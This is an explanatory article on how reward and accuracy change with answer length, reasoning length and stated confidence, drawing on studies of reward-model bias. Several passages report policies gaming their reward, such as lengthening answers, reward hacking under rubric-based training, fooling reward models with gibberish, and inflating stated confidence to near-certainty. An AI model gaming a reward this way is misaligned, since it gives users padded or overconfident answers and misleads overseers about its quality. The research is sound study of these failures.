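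The curve also pools answers to different prompts, which could create a bend that no single prompt has. Suppose reward rises by 0.01 per token on every prompt, without limit. Suppose also that answers to prompts that usually get 200-token answers score one point lower, at every length, than answers to prompts that usually get 100-token answers. The observed curve would then be flat between 100 and 200 tokens, but a policy would still gain one point by lengthening its answer to any one prompt from 100 to 200 tokens.

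Pooling answers to different prompts can considerably change the apparent effect of length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled all the prompts, but only 0.10 when they calculated it separately for each prompt. One of the five models had a negative correlation within prompts. Best-of-n sampling and many forms of reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation matters more for them.

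Training can also push answers well past 100 tokens, even though the curve is flat beyond that point. Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to label preference pairs, then trained policies on the labels with DPO. With the ordinary Qwen-based reward model, the policy's answers averaged 254 tokens on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. With a version corrected for length, and the rest of the training unchanged, they averaged 174.

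There are at least two possible reasons. Reward may keep rising with length on these instructions, which differ from the dialogues used to fit the curve. Or the policy may have learned from pairs of short answers that longer is better and applied this to longer answers. DPO uses only the preference labels, so a policy trained with it doesn't receive the lower marginal reward that a flat curve would give at 250 tokens.

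### Answers of a thousand tokens and more

Recent models often write much longer answers than those in the dialogues that Zhao and colleagues used. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training dataset of expert-level instructions whose answers average about 1,300 tokens, 13 times the length at which the fitted curve bends. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (roughly 500 to 1,400 tokens) during training against checklists of desired content. The research organization Epoch AI has also found that models' responses to benchmark questions are getting longer.

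There is little reason to expect the bend to stay at 100 tokens for such answers. In the WebGPT results, the average length went from 100 to 230 tokens, and reward rose by 0.82 with almost no gain inside the length bins. The average score must have been considerably higher at the new lengths than at the old ones, which conflicts with a universal bend at 100 tokens. The typical answer in the WebGPT preference data has 169 tokens, so the bend may depend on the lengths that a reward model saw in training. Two datasets aren't enough to establish this, especially since the reward models also differ.

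Reward models from 2024 onward may behave differently from earlier ones. Fein and colleagues tested four of them on RewardBench 2, a later version of the RewardBench benchmark in which many answers are longer than 2,000 characters. The rank correlation between score and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for these four, compared with 0.61 for an older model. These figures pool different prompts, and a rank correlation can't show whether reward still rises at the longest lengths. But the figures make it unlikely that recent reward models simply give long answers lower scores.

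Even a well-measured curve of reward against length for ordinary text may not hold for unusual text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the reward for meaningless text can jump sharply when the text is very long, instead of growing steadily.

### Concise and verbose answers to math problems

To lengthen answers while keeping their conclusions correct, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with known solutions. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct answer to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation and context but keeping the same result. The longer versions averaged 477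 words.

The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If length had no effect, the two rates would be equal.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
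| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. Its 83.7% score therefore reflects a preference for longer text, and it would probably have chosen a long wrong answer over a short correct one just as readily. The four newer models gave lower scores to wordy answers. For the Allen AI model, lengthening a correct answer removed most of its advantage over a wrong one.

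Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal between the old and new models to overcorrection. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to avoid favoring long answers, and may have taught the models to favor short ones. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the models also differ in size, architecture and the rest of their data. A grade-school problem rarely needs 477 words, so some penalty for length could match what readers want. But a penalty large enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one is hard to defend.

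The experiment compares only two lengths, 171 and 477 words, so it can't show whether a model's reward changes steadily from one to the other or peaks somewhere in between. At about four tokens for every three words, these lengths are roughly 230 and 640 tokens, so the experiment also leaves out the range below 100 tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise.

The percentages don't measure the change in reward either. A model that separates right from wrong answers by a wide margin can score a verbose answer many points lower without changing its ranking. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 10.7 points for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B and 2.8 for the Allen AI model. The larger drop for the Allen AI model may partly reflect its narrower margins, though each model has its own reward scale.

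The comparison also includes the side effects of rewriting, because only the verbose answer was rewritten. A second rewrite, as in RATE, would have removed many of these effects.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the effect of length may be uneven. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each math problem without requesting a particular length, the correlation between score and length within a problem averaged only 0.08 in absolute value across the five models. Ordinary variation in length had little effect, even though nearly tripling the length had a large one. The score might stay almost flat near the usual length and fall when answers are much longer, or the reward models might penalize padding but not natural differences in length.

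The newer models' scores thus correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2 but fall when math answers are made more verbose. These results are compatible because RewardBench 2 contains many kinds of prompts and its longer answers may be better, whereas the math experiment adds words to an answer that was already complete. A single figure for a model's length bias would not show this difference.

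### The saturating curve in AlpacaEval

Developers also compare whole language models by asking another model to judge their answers. One such benchmark, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each, and a judge based on the same model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

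AlpacaEval's judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with a request to be as concise as possible, with no instruction about length, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The win rate rose at each step for all six. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% to 50.0% to 64.3%. The three levels show no reversal, but they can't show whether the curve flattens, because a request for detail doesn't set a fixed number of words and the spacing between the levels is therefore unknown.

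To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the score difference made up of three terms:

score difference = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh((Lₘ − L_b)/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ

The first term is the general difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second, Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of their answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length across instructions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction, which can affect the two models differently. Setting the second term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

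The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) determines the assumed shape. It is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. As an invented example, take two equally good models, a φ of 1 and a standard deviation of 400 tokens:

| Extra tokens | Value of tanh | Chance of winning | Chance with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46 | 61% | 62% |
| 400 | 0.76 | 68% | 73% |
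| 800 | 0.96 | 72% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 73% | 98% |

The first 400 extra tokens add 18 percentage points to the win rate, and the next 1,200 add 5. Dubois and colleagues chose a function that flattens in this way because they expected strong diminishing returns to length, so the flattening is an assumption of their method and isn't evidence that the judge's preference saturates. They also needed a function that changes sign when the two models swap places, so that the two win rates add up to 100%. Many other functions have this property, including some that rise and then fall.

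The assumed curve, unlike the one that Zhao and colleagues fitted, is based on the difference between two answers' lengths, so it predicts the same effect for 300 tokens against 100 as for 1,300 against 1,100. The point at which it levels off also depends on s, which is different for each tested model, and the curve can't reverse direction. If the judge scored answers somewhat longer than the baseline's higher and much longer ones lower, the regression would still fit a single direction for the whole range, and the two effects could cancel out to give a φ near zero.

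The adjustment works well by the measures Dubois and colleagues chose. With it, the baseline model's win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.07). Models with short answers gained the most. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 29.0% to 40.4%.

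The score can be manipulated when a model rarely writes answers as long as the baseline's, because the regression then has little evidence about equal lengths. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length, which raised the score from an unadjusted 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted score.

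Even without manipulation, the win rate still depends somewhat on the length instruction after the adjustment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate ranged from 7.4% when asked to be concise to 12.8% when asked to be verbose before the adjustment, and from 15.8% to 22.0% after it. On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, the gap shrank by only a third, from 0.61 to 0.41. The verbose answers may have been better, since a request for detail can add useful content along with words. Or the assumed curve may fit this model's answers poorly and leave part of the length effect in place.

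## Reasoning length and the accuracy of answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, often over thousands of tokens. On math and programming problems, researchers can check the answer, so a dose-response curve can plot correctness against reasoning length instead of using a reward model's score. A reward model's length bias then can't explain a peak in the curve.

### Training models to different lengths

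Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to lengthen a model's reasoning, and developers have invented several penalties to limit this. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, used such penalties to train policies with different average reasoning lengths. They started from three small models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained all three on math problems, and the DeepSeek model separately on programming problems.

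For math, they trained the DeepSeek model with five methods. Two had no length penalty and differed in how they averaged the training loss over long and short answers. The other three favored shorter correct answers, each at several strengths. In the remaining experiments, they used one method without a penalty and one with the adaptive length penalty (ALP), which sets the reward to

R = C − β × L × max(a, 1/G)

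C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length. The policy samples G answers to each problem, and a is the share that are correct. A larger β produces shorter answers, and the penalty per token is heaviest on problems that the policy usually solves.

The researchers then plotted each policy's accuracy against its average length. For the DeepSeek model, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four sets of math problems and on both sets of programming problems. Accuracy was also much lower at longer lengths for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The best ALP policy got 24.7% of answers right with about 6,600 tokens, while the policy without a penalty got 19.5% right with over 12,000.

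That gap is about one and a half problems out of 30. Each point on the curve comes from a single trained policy, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of it. The pattern repeats across penalties and problem sets, which is better evidence, although Nohara and colleagues don't report a formal test for a reversal.

There were exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the policy without a penalty did as well as the best ALP policy or slightly better. On AIME 2025, the hardest set, accuracy rose with length over nearly the whole range tested, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on these problems may peak at a length beyond that range.

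Policies that write short answers process fewer tokens per training step, so they might do worse because they have learned less. To test this on the DeepSeek model, the researchers compared all policies after the same training time, 576 GPU-hours, which gave the short-answer policies more steps. The policies with the strongest penalties still did worse, which supports the rising side of the curve.

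The other check tested whether a tight token limit caused the decline in accuracy. Doubling the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the decline, and about as many answers reached the limit as before, so a tight limit wasn't the cause. But some answers may never finish at any limit, and these could still account for part of the decline.

### One answer or the most common answer

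Whether accuracy starts to fall as reasoning gets longer also depends on how researchers measure it. Sample accuracy is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer among many samples is correct. Nohara and colleagues found that mode accuracy kept rising with reasoning length even where sample accuracy leveled off or fell.

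In an invented example, three policies each answer the same 10 problems many times. On problems where the most common answer is wrong, 60% of samples give that wrong answer and 10% give the right one.

| Policy | Problems where the most common answer is right | Right samples on those problems | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 5 | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Medium reasoning | 6 | 90% | 58% | 60% |
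| Long reasoning | 8 | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The long-reasoning policy finds the right answer to more problems, but less consistently. It is right in 60% of samples on eight problems and 10% on the other two, so its sample accuracy is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. To match the medium policy's 58%, it would have to be right in 70% of samples on the eight problems. As reasoning gets longer, accuracy on the same outputs therefore rises and then falls if users see one answer, but keeps rising if the developer takes a vote among many.

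The researchers measured the spread directly by calculating "mode leakage", the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer. For programs, they counted two solutions as the same answer if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. In the example, mode leakage is 30% for short reasoning, 22% for medium and 40% for long. The real results often had the same U shape. Policies with short reasoning had not settled on an answer. Policies with long reasoning also gave scattered answers, but their most common answer was right more often.

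This refines an earlier explanation by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They pictured a model's answers as a normal distribution along a line, with reward forming a bell curve around the right answer. If D is the distance between the two centers and V is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

exp(−D²/(2V)) / √(2πV)

This is highest when V = D². If the typical answer is far from the right one, adding spread at first brings more samples near the right answer, then scatters them too widely. If the typical answer is already close, any added spread lowers the reward. This is only an analogy for math, because 41 is as wrong as 4,000 if the answer is 42. It also keeps the typical answer fixed, whereas in Nohara and colleagues' experiments longer reasoning moved the typical answer toward the right one while increasing the spread.

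Ghosal and colleagues found that splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer gave up to 22% higher accuracy than using the budget to extend a single attempt.

### Three curves that are easy to confuse

Accuracy can fall with length in three different comparisons, and each has its own source of error.

| What is compared | Same questions at every length? | What else may differ |
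|---|---|---|
| Policies trained to different lengths | Yes | Other effects of the length penalty |
| Several samples from one model on one question | Yes | Long samples may be attempts that got stuck |
| One model's answers to different questions | No | Difficulty of the questions |

Comparing answers to different questions is the least informative way to study the effect of length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) grouped 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems by length and found that accuracy fell steadily as length increased. It concludes that the extra computation in long answers is largely unproductive. But models write more on hard questions, up to 2.9 times as much in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), and they also get more of those questions wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall with length across questions even if length doesn't affect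 accuracy on any individual question.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of curve with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Across questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, one model's right answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its wrong answers 6,106. The other model's averaged 2,907 and 6,521. The experiment capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, which probably cut off many of the wrong ones.

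To compare answers to the same question, they drew 10 samples per question, ranked them by length and averaged accuracy at each rank. One model did best with its second-shortest samples on MATH and its fourth-shortest on the easier GSM8K problems. The other did best with its shortest samples on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. These peaks are much less pronounced than the gap between right and wrong answers across questions.

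In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for differences between questions in another way. They collected 16 answers per question from each of ten models, then subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. Shorter answers were still more accurate for most models, especially on harder math questions. A correlation like this shows whether accuracy tends to rise or fall with length, but not the length at which accuracy is highest.

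Comparing answers to the same question still doesn't show that length itself lowers accuracy. A model may write more because an attempt has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues found that the share of reasoning steps in abandoned lines of thought predicted errors better than length did. When they deleted the abandoned parts from incorrect answers and let the models continue, accuracy rose substantially. Failed attempts therefore seem to make later reasoning worse, and long answers may be less accurate partly because they contain more failed attempts.

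In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) more directly dispute that length itself affects accuracy. They paired short and long answers to the same question from the same model, with the long answer at least 1.5 times the length of the short one, and kept only pairs that followed the same plan. In ordinary samples from one version of Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. In the same-plan pairs, the long answers of 13 independently trained reasoning models were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on 500 MATH problems. For five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, they were 1.9 points more accurate.

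This is good evidence that extra words alone do little harm. But longer reasoning may also give a model more chances to abandon a good plan, and matching on the plan excludes that effect from the comparison. The design also can't rule out that accuracy peaks at a length between or beyond the two in each pair.

### Where the question is neither easy nor hopeless

Reasoning length can change accuracy only on problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed with more than twelve digits, regardless of how long it reasoned. On several individual AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose with reasoning length, peaked and then fell.

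*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model answered correctly in 25% to 75% of samples, accuracy had a clear peak at a certain reasoning length. It hardly changed with length on easier or harder questions.

Their way of measuring length may have created part of this peak. For each question, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, then measured how many standard deviations each answer was from that mean. With only four correct answers, none of them can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, so any answer further out must be wrong, even if length has no effect on accuracy. Sampling more answers per question reduces this artifact.

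### Cutting and extending the same reasoning

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the length of a single piece of reasoning. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off the same reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. Across six models, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where accuracy first reached its maximum. Answers based on the complete reasoning were 9.03 percentage points less accurate than answers based on reasoning cut off at that point.

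The second figure probably exaggerates the harm, because it compares accuracy at the end of the reasoning with the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of about 30 cutoff points. An estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the highest of the 30 estimates would be about 25 points above the true value by chance. The study's step-by-step results are easier to trust. Late in the reasoning, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and among the rest, decreases became more common relative to increases. This suggests that accuracy mostly levels off, with some decline.

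Ghosal and colleagues made models reason for longer by removing the stop marker whenever a model tried to stop and adding the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. A study that compared only the first two lengths would have found a gain of 5.1 points, while one that compared only the first and last would have found a loss of 11.9 points. However, forced continuation is an unusual way to lengthen reasoning, and "Wait" may act as a hint that the answer is wrong even when the model has already found the right one.

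### Whether stronger models move the peak

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *When More is Less*. They gave difficult MATH questions to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and collected 60 solutions of varied length per question. Accuracy was highest for solutions with 14 steps in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps in the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the optimal length was longer on harder questions. The optimal lengths may differ less between models when measured in tokens, if larger models write longer steps.

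Their explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to make a mistake. In a simplified, invented example, suppose a problem has T additions, split equally among N steps, and each step fails with probability a + b(T/N)². The term a covers slips that can happen in any step, and b covers the difficulty of doing several additions at once. The chance that every step succeeds is highest near N = T√(b/a).

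| Case | T | a | b | Best number of steps | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 12 | 78% |
| Harder problem | 48 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 24 | 62% |
| Model better at large steps | 24 | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 6 | 89% |
| Model with fewer slips | 24 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 24 | 89% |

The last two models are equally accurate at their best lengths, but one has a shorter best length than the starting model and the other a longer one. A stronger model therefore has a shorter best length only if it has improved mainly at taking large steps.

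Other work mostly agrees with Wu and colleagues. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that larger models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families settled on shorter reasoning during reinforcement learning, and that harder tasks led to longer reasoning. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory to predict the same effect of model size.

For the most capable models, there is less evidence, and it comes from comparing reasoning effort settings, mostly on visual tasks. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results varied by task, rising from 4 to 10 correct out of 10 on driven pendulums but falling from 7 to 5 on a task about stress in transparent materials. In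 *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the highest effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, and spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

Comparing models doesn't establish where accuracy peaks either. Across ten models in *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles, those that used more reasoning tokens solved fewer puzzles, with a correlation of −0.75. Weaker models may write more, so this doesn't show that any of them would do better with less reasoning.

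## Stated confidence and reward

The right confidence for an answer is its chance of being correct, so researchers can work out how reward should change with stated confidence before they measure it. They can't do the same for length, because nobody can say in advance how long a good answer should be.

### The right curve has a peak

Forecasters grade stated probabilities with scoring rules. One version of the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, is

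score = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. At a stated confidence of 0, it scores 0 if correct and 1 if wrong, so its expected score is 0.30. At a confidence of 0.7 the expected score is 0.79, and at full confidence it is 0.70. If p is the chance of being correct, the expected score is

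1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

This is a parabola with its peak at c = p.

| Chance of being correct | Confidence 0 | Confidence 0.2 | Confidence 0.7 | Confidence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one proper because stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A reward that keeps rising with confidence is therefore faulty for any answer that might be wrong. A good reward has to rise until the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct, then fall. That probability differs between answers, so the confidence at the peak of an average curve may be wrong for all of them.

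### High and low numbers on the same answer

The main evidence that reward models favor high confidence comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added an instruction to rate confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness" from 0 to 10. They put a random number after each answer, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or 7 to 10 for high. The reward models scored the answers under four conditions.

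| Condition | Answers compared |
|---|---|
| No confidence stated | The preferred answer and the rejected one |
| Confidence reversed | The preferred answer with low confidence and the rejected one with high |
| Preferred answer only | The same preferred answer with high and with low confidence |
| Rejected answer only | The same rejected answer with high and with low confidence |

When the answers stated no confidence, the two models in the main test, ArmoRM and a model trained with DPO, usually scored the preferred answer higher. When the preferred answer stated low confidence and the rejected answer stated high confidence, they favored the rejected answer much more often. When two answers differed only in stated confidence, both models consistently scored the more confident one higher, even for rejected answers. Every other reward model Leng and colleagues tested showed the same bias,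 to varying degrees. The bias was weaker without the instruction that explained the confidence scale.

The experiment compared only high and low confidence, with no answers at 4, 5 or 6, so it can't show whether reward peaks in the middle of the scale. A preference for high numbers also isn't always a fault. For the answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the quadratic rule gives an average score of 0.755 over the numbers 7 to 10 and 0.475 over 0 to 3. In general, the difference between these averages is 1.4p − 0.7, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so a perfectly calibrated reward would favor the high range whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Most preferred answers in RewardBench probably meet that condition.

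The preference for high confidence scores on rejected answers is stronger evidence, but "rejected" means only that the other answer was better. Leng and colleagues print one rejected answer that explains how to detail a car by washing it, vacuuming the interior, then polishing and waxing the exterior. Nothing in it is obviously wrong, so high confidence in its accuracy would be reasonable. A stricter test needs answers known to be false.

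### Training toward certainty

Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that language models state before and after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models' confidence ratings were spread out before RLHF and bunched near the top of the scale afterward.

They then trained their own models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The AUC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The last column adds accuracy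 and calibration error, giving an upper limit on the average stated confidence. PPO-M and PPO-C are corrections that the next part explains.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
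| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 82% |

According to the paper, ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but here the calibration error fell because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. The same happened on three of the other five question sets for this model. The third row fits the paper's explanation better. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the policy could gain reward by raising the number. Its calibration error and AUC are as expected from a policy that reports near-certainty on almost every question.

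A model can be overconfident after training even if the reward didn't favor confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model stated no confidence during training. When the model was later asked for its confidence, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness was 0.37. Since 37% of its answers were wrong, it would have gotten the same score by claiming full certainty every time. The untrained model was badly overconfident too, so a reward that ignores confidence can leave the problem in place. A penalty on length can also cause overconfidence.

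The cleanest comparison in the table is between the third and fourth rows, because both runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Correcting that model reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.12.

### Two corrections and their limits

PPO-M corrects the reward model before the policy trains on it. Each training pair becomes four answers: the preferred answer with a high number and with a low one, and the rejected answer with a high number and with a low one. The loss is

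−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the score, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score difference into a probability. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on pairs of answers. Where ratings were available, one answer in each pair was much better than the other. The corrected model gave rejected answers higher scores when they stated low confidence, and it still ranked preferred answers above rejected ones about as well as before.

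The loss compares only high stated confidence with low, so it doesn't determine which level in between should get the most reward. Suppose the reward model can predict only that an answer has a 70% chance of being the preferred one. The loss then trains it to give the high-confidence version log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, more reward than the low-confidence version. High confidence is appropriate for this answer, but the loss doesn't favor a stated confidence of 7 over one of 10.

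PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the policy's reward is calculated:

reward = r + w(r − m)(c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with the confidence statement removed, m is a running average of past scores, and w is 2 in the main experiments. With m = 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 1, 2 or 3 at confidences of 0, 0.5 and 1. An answer that scores 0 gets 1, 0 or −1. For any given answer, the reward changes linearly with confidence, so an ideal policy would state only 0 or 10. It would state 10 even for an answer only slightly better than average.

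At w = 2, every answer with a stated confidence of zero earns m, so improving the answer does not raise its reward. This may be one reason stronger corrections slightly reduce quality. When Leng and colleagues raised w from 0.5 to 2, calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.16 to 0.05, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell, from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10.

Each correction reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, mainly by making the policy less confident overall. The AUC on CommonsenseQA was no higher than before training. A policy that gave 77% confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error on that dataset, but its confidence would be useless for spotting mistakes. Using both corrections together gave a calibration error of 0.18, worse than either alone.

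A version of PPO-M for DPO improved discrimination more. On GSM8K, with written reasoning, it raised a Mistral model's AUC from 0.53 to 0.72 and reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.19.

### Doubt expressed in words

People usually express doubt in words. Fein and colleagues tested one such phrase by putting either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer, on four sets of questions with known solutions. They knew which answers were wrong, so the test avoids the ambiguity of rejected answers in RewardBench.

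They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. This ranking agrees with the quadratic rule, under which confidence raises the score of a correct answer and lowers the score of a wrong one.

All five reward models departed from this ranking. On average, they chose the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The table averages each model's results over the four sets of questions. A model "knows" the answer if it ranks the correct one first when no answer is hedged.

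| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Direct correct answer beats hedged one, model knows | Direct correct answer beats hedged one, model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 34% | 70% | 54% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 5% | 98% | 94% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 5% | 99% | 91% |
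| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 13% | 97% | 92% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 26% | 95% | 74% |

On the grade-school math questions, every model scored a correct answer with a few words of doubt below a direct wrong answer more than half the time. When the answer was wrong, the newer models were also less likely than the 2023 model, DeBERTa, to score the hedged version above the direct one.

The last two columns show whether a model's preference depends on its own knowledge. A model that ranks a correct answer below a wrong one in effect treats the correct answer as probably wrong, so it should prefer the hedged version of that answer. The Skywork models almost never did. The Allen AI model did about a quarter of the time overall, and in most such cases on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. On PlausibleQA it also preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones 63%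 of the time, contrary to the paper's statement that all the models prefer direct wrong answers.

The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, and the newer models had already scored padded math answers lower, so some of the penalty may be for wordiness. The experiment also tests only one phrase, so it can't show whether "probably" lowers reward less than "I'm not entirely sure", or whether reward falls steadily as the stated doubt increases.

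Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal state that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed the score. The accuracy lost to hedging shrank to less than 2 points for every model, and DeBERTa became 3.6 points more accurate with the hedge than without it.

### Why words and numbers need separate curves

Researchers can check a stated confidence of 70% against the accuracy of many answers, but "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't give them a number to check. One reader may take it to mean 60% and another 90%, so the quadratic rule doesn't determine how much the phrase should lower the reward. Fein and colleagues' ranking specifies only the order of the scores.

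Counting words is an even rougher measure. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a hand-made reward meant to imitate raters who favor confident answers. It adds a bonus equal to the share of 11 listed expressions, including "certainly", "definitely" and "sure", that appear in the answer, up to a maximum of 0.5. The first five expressions add about 0.09 each and the sixth adds 0.05, after which the bonus stays at 0.5. The count ignores context, so "I'm not sure" gets the same bonus as "I'm sure".

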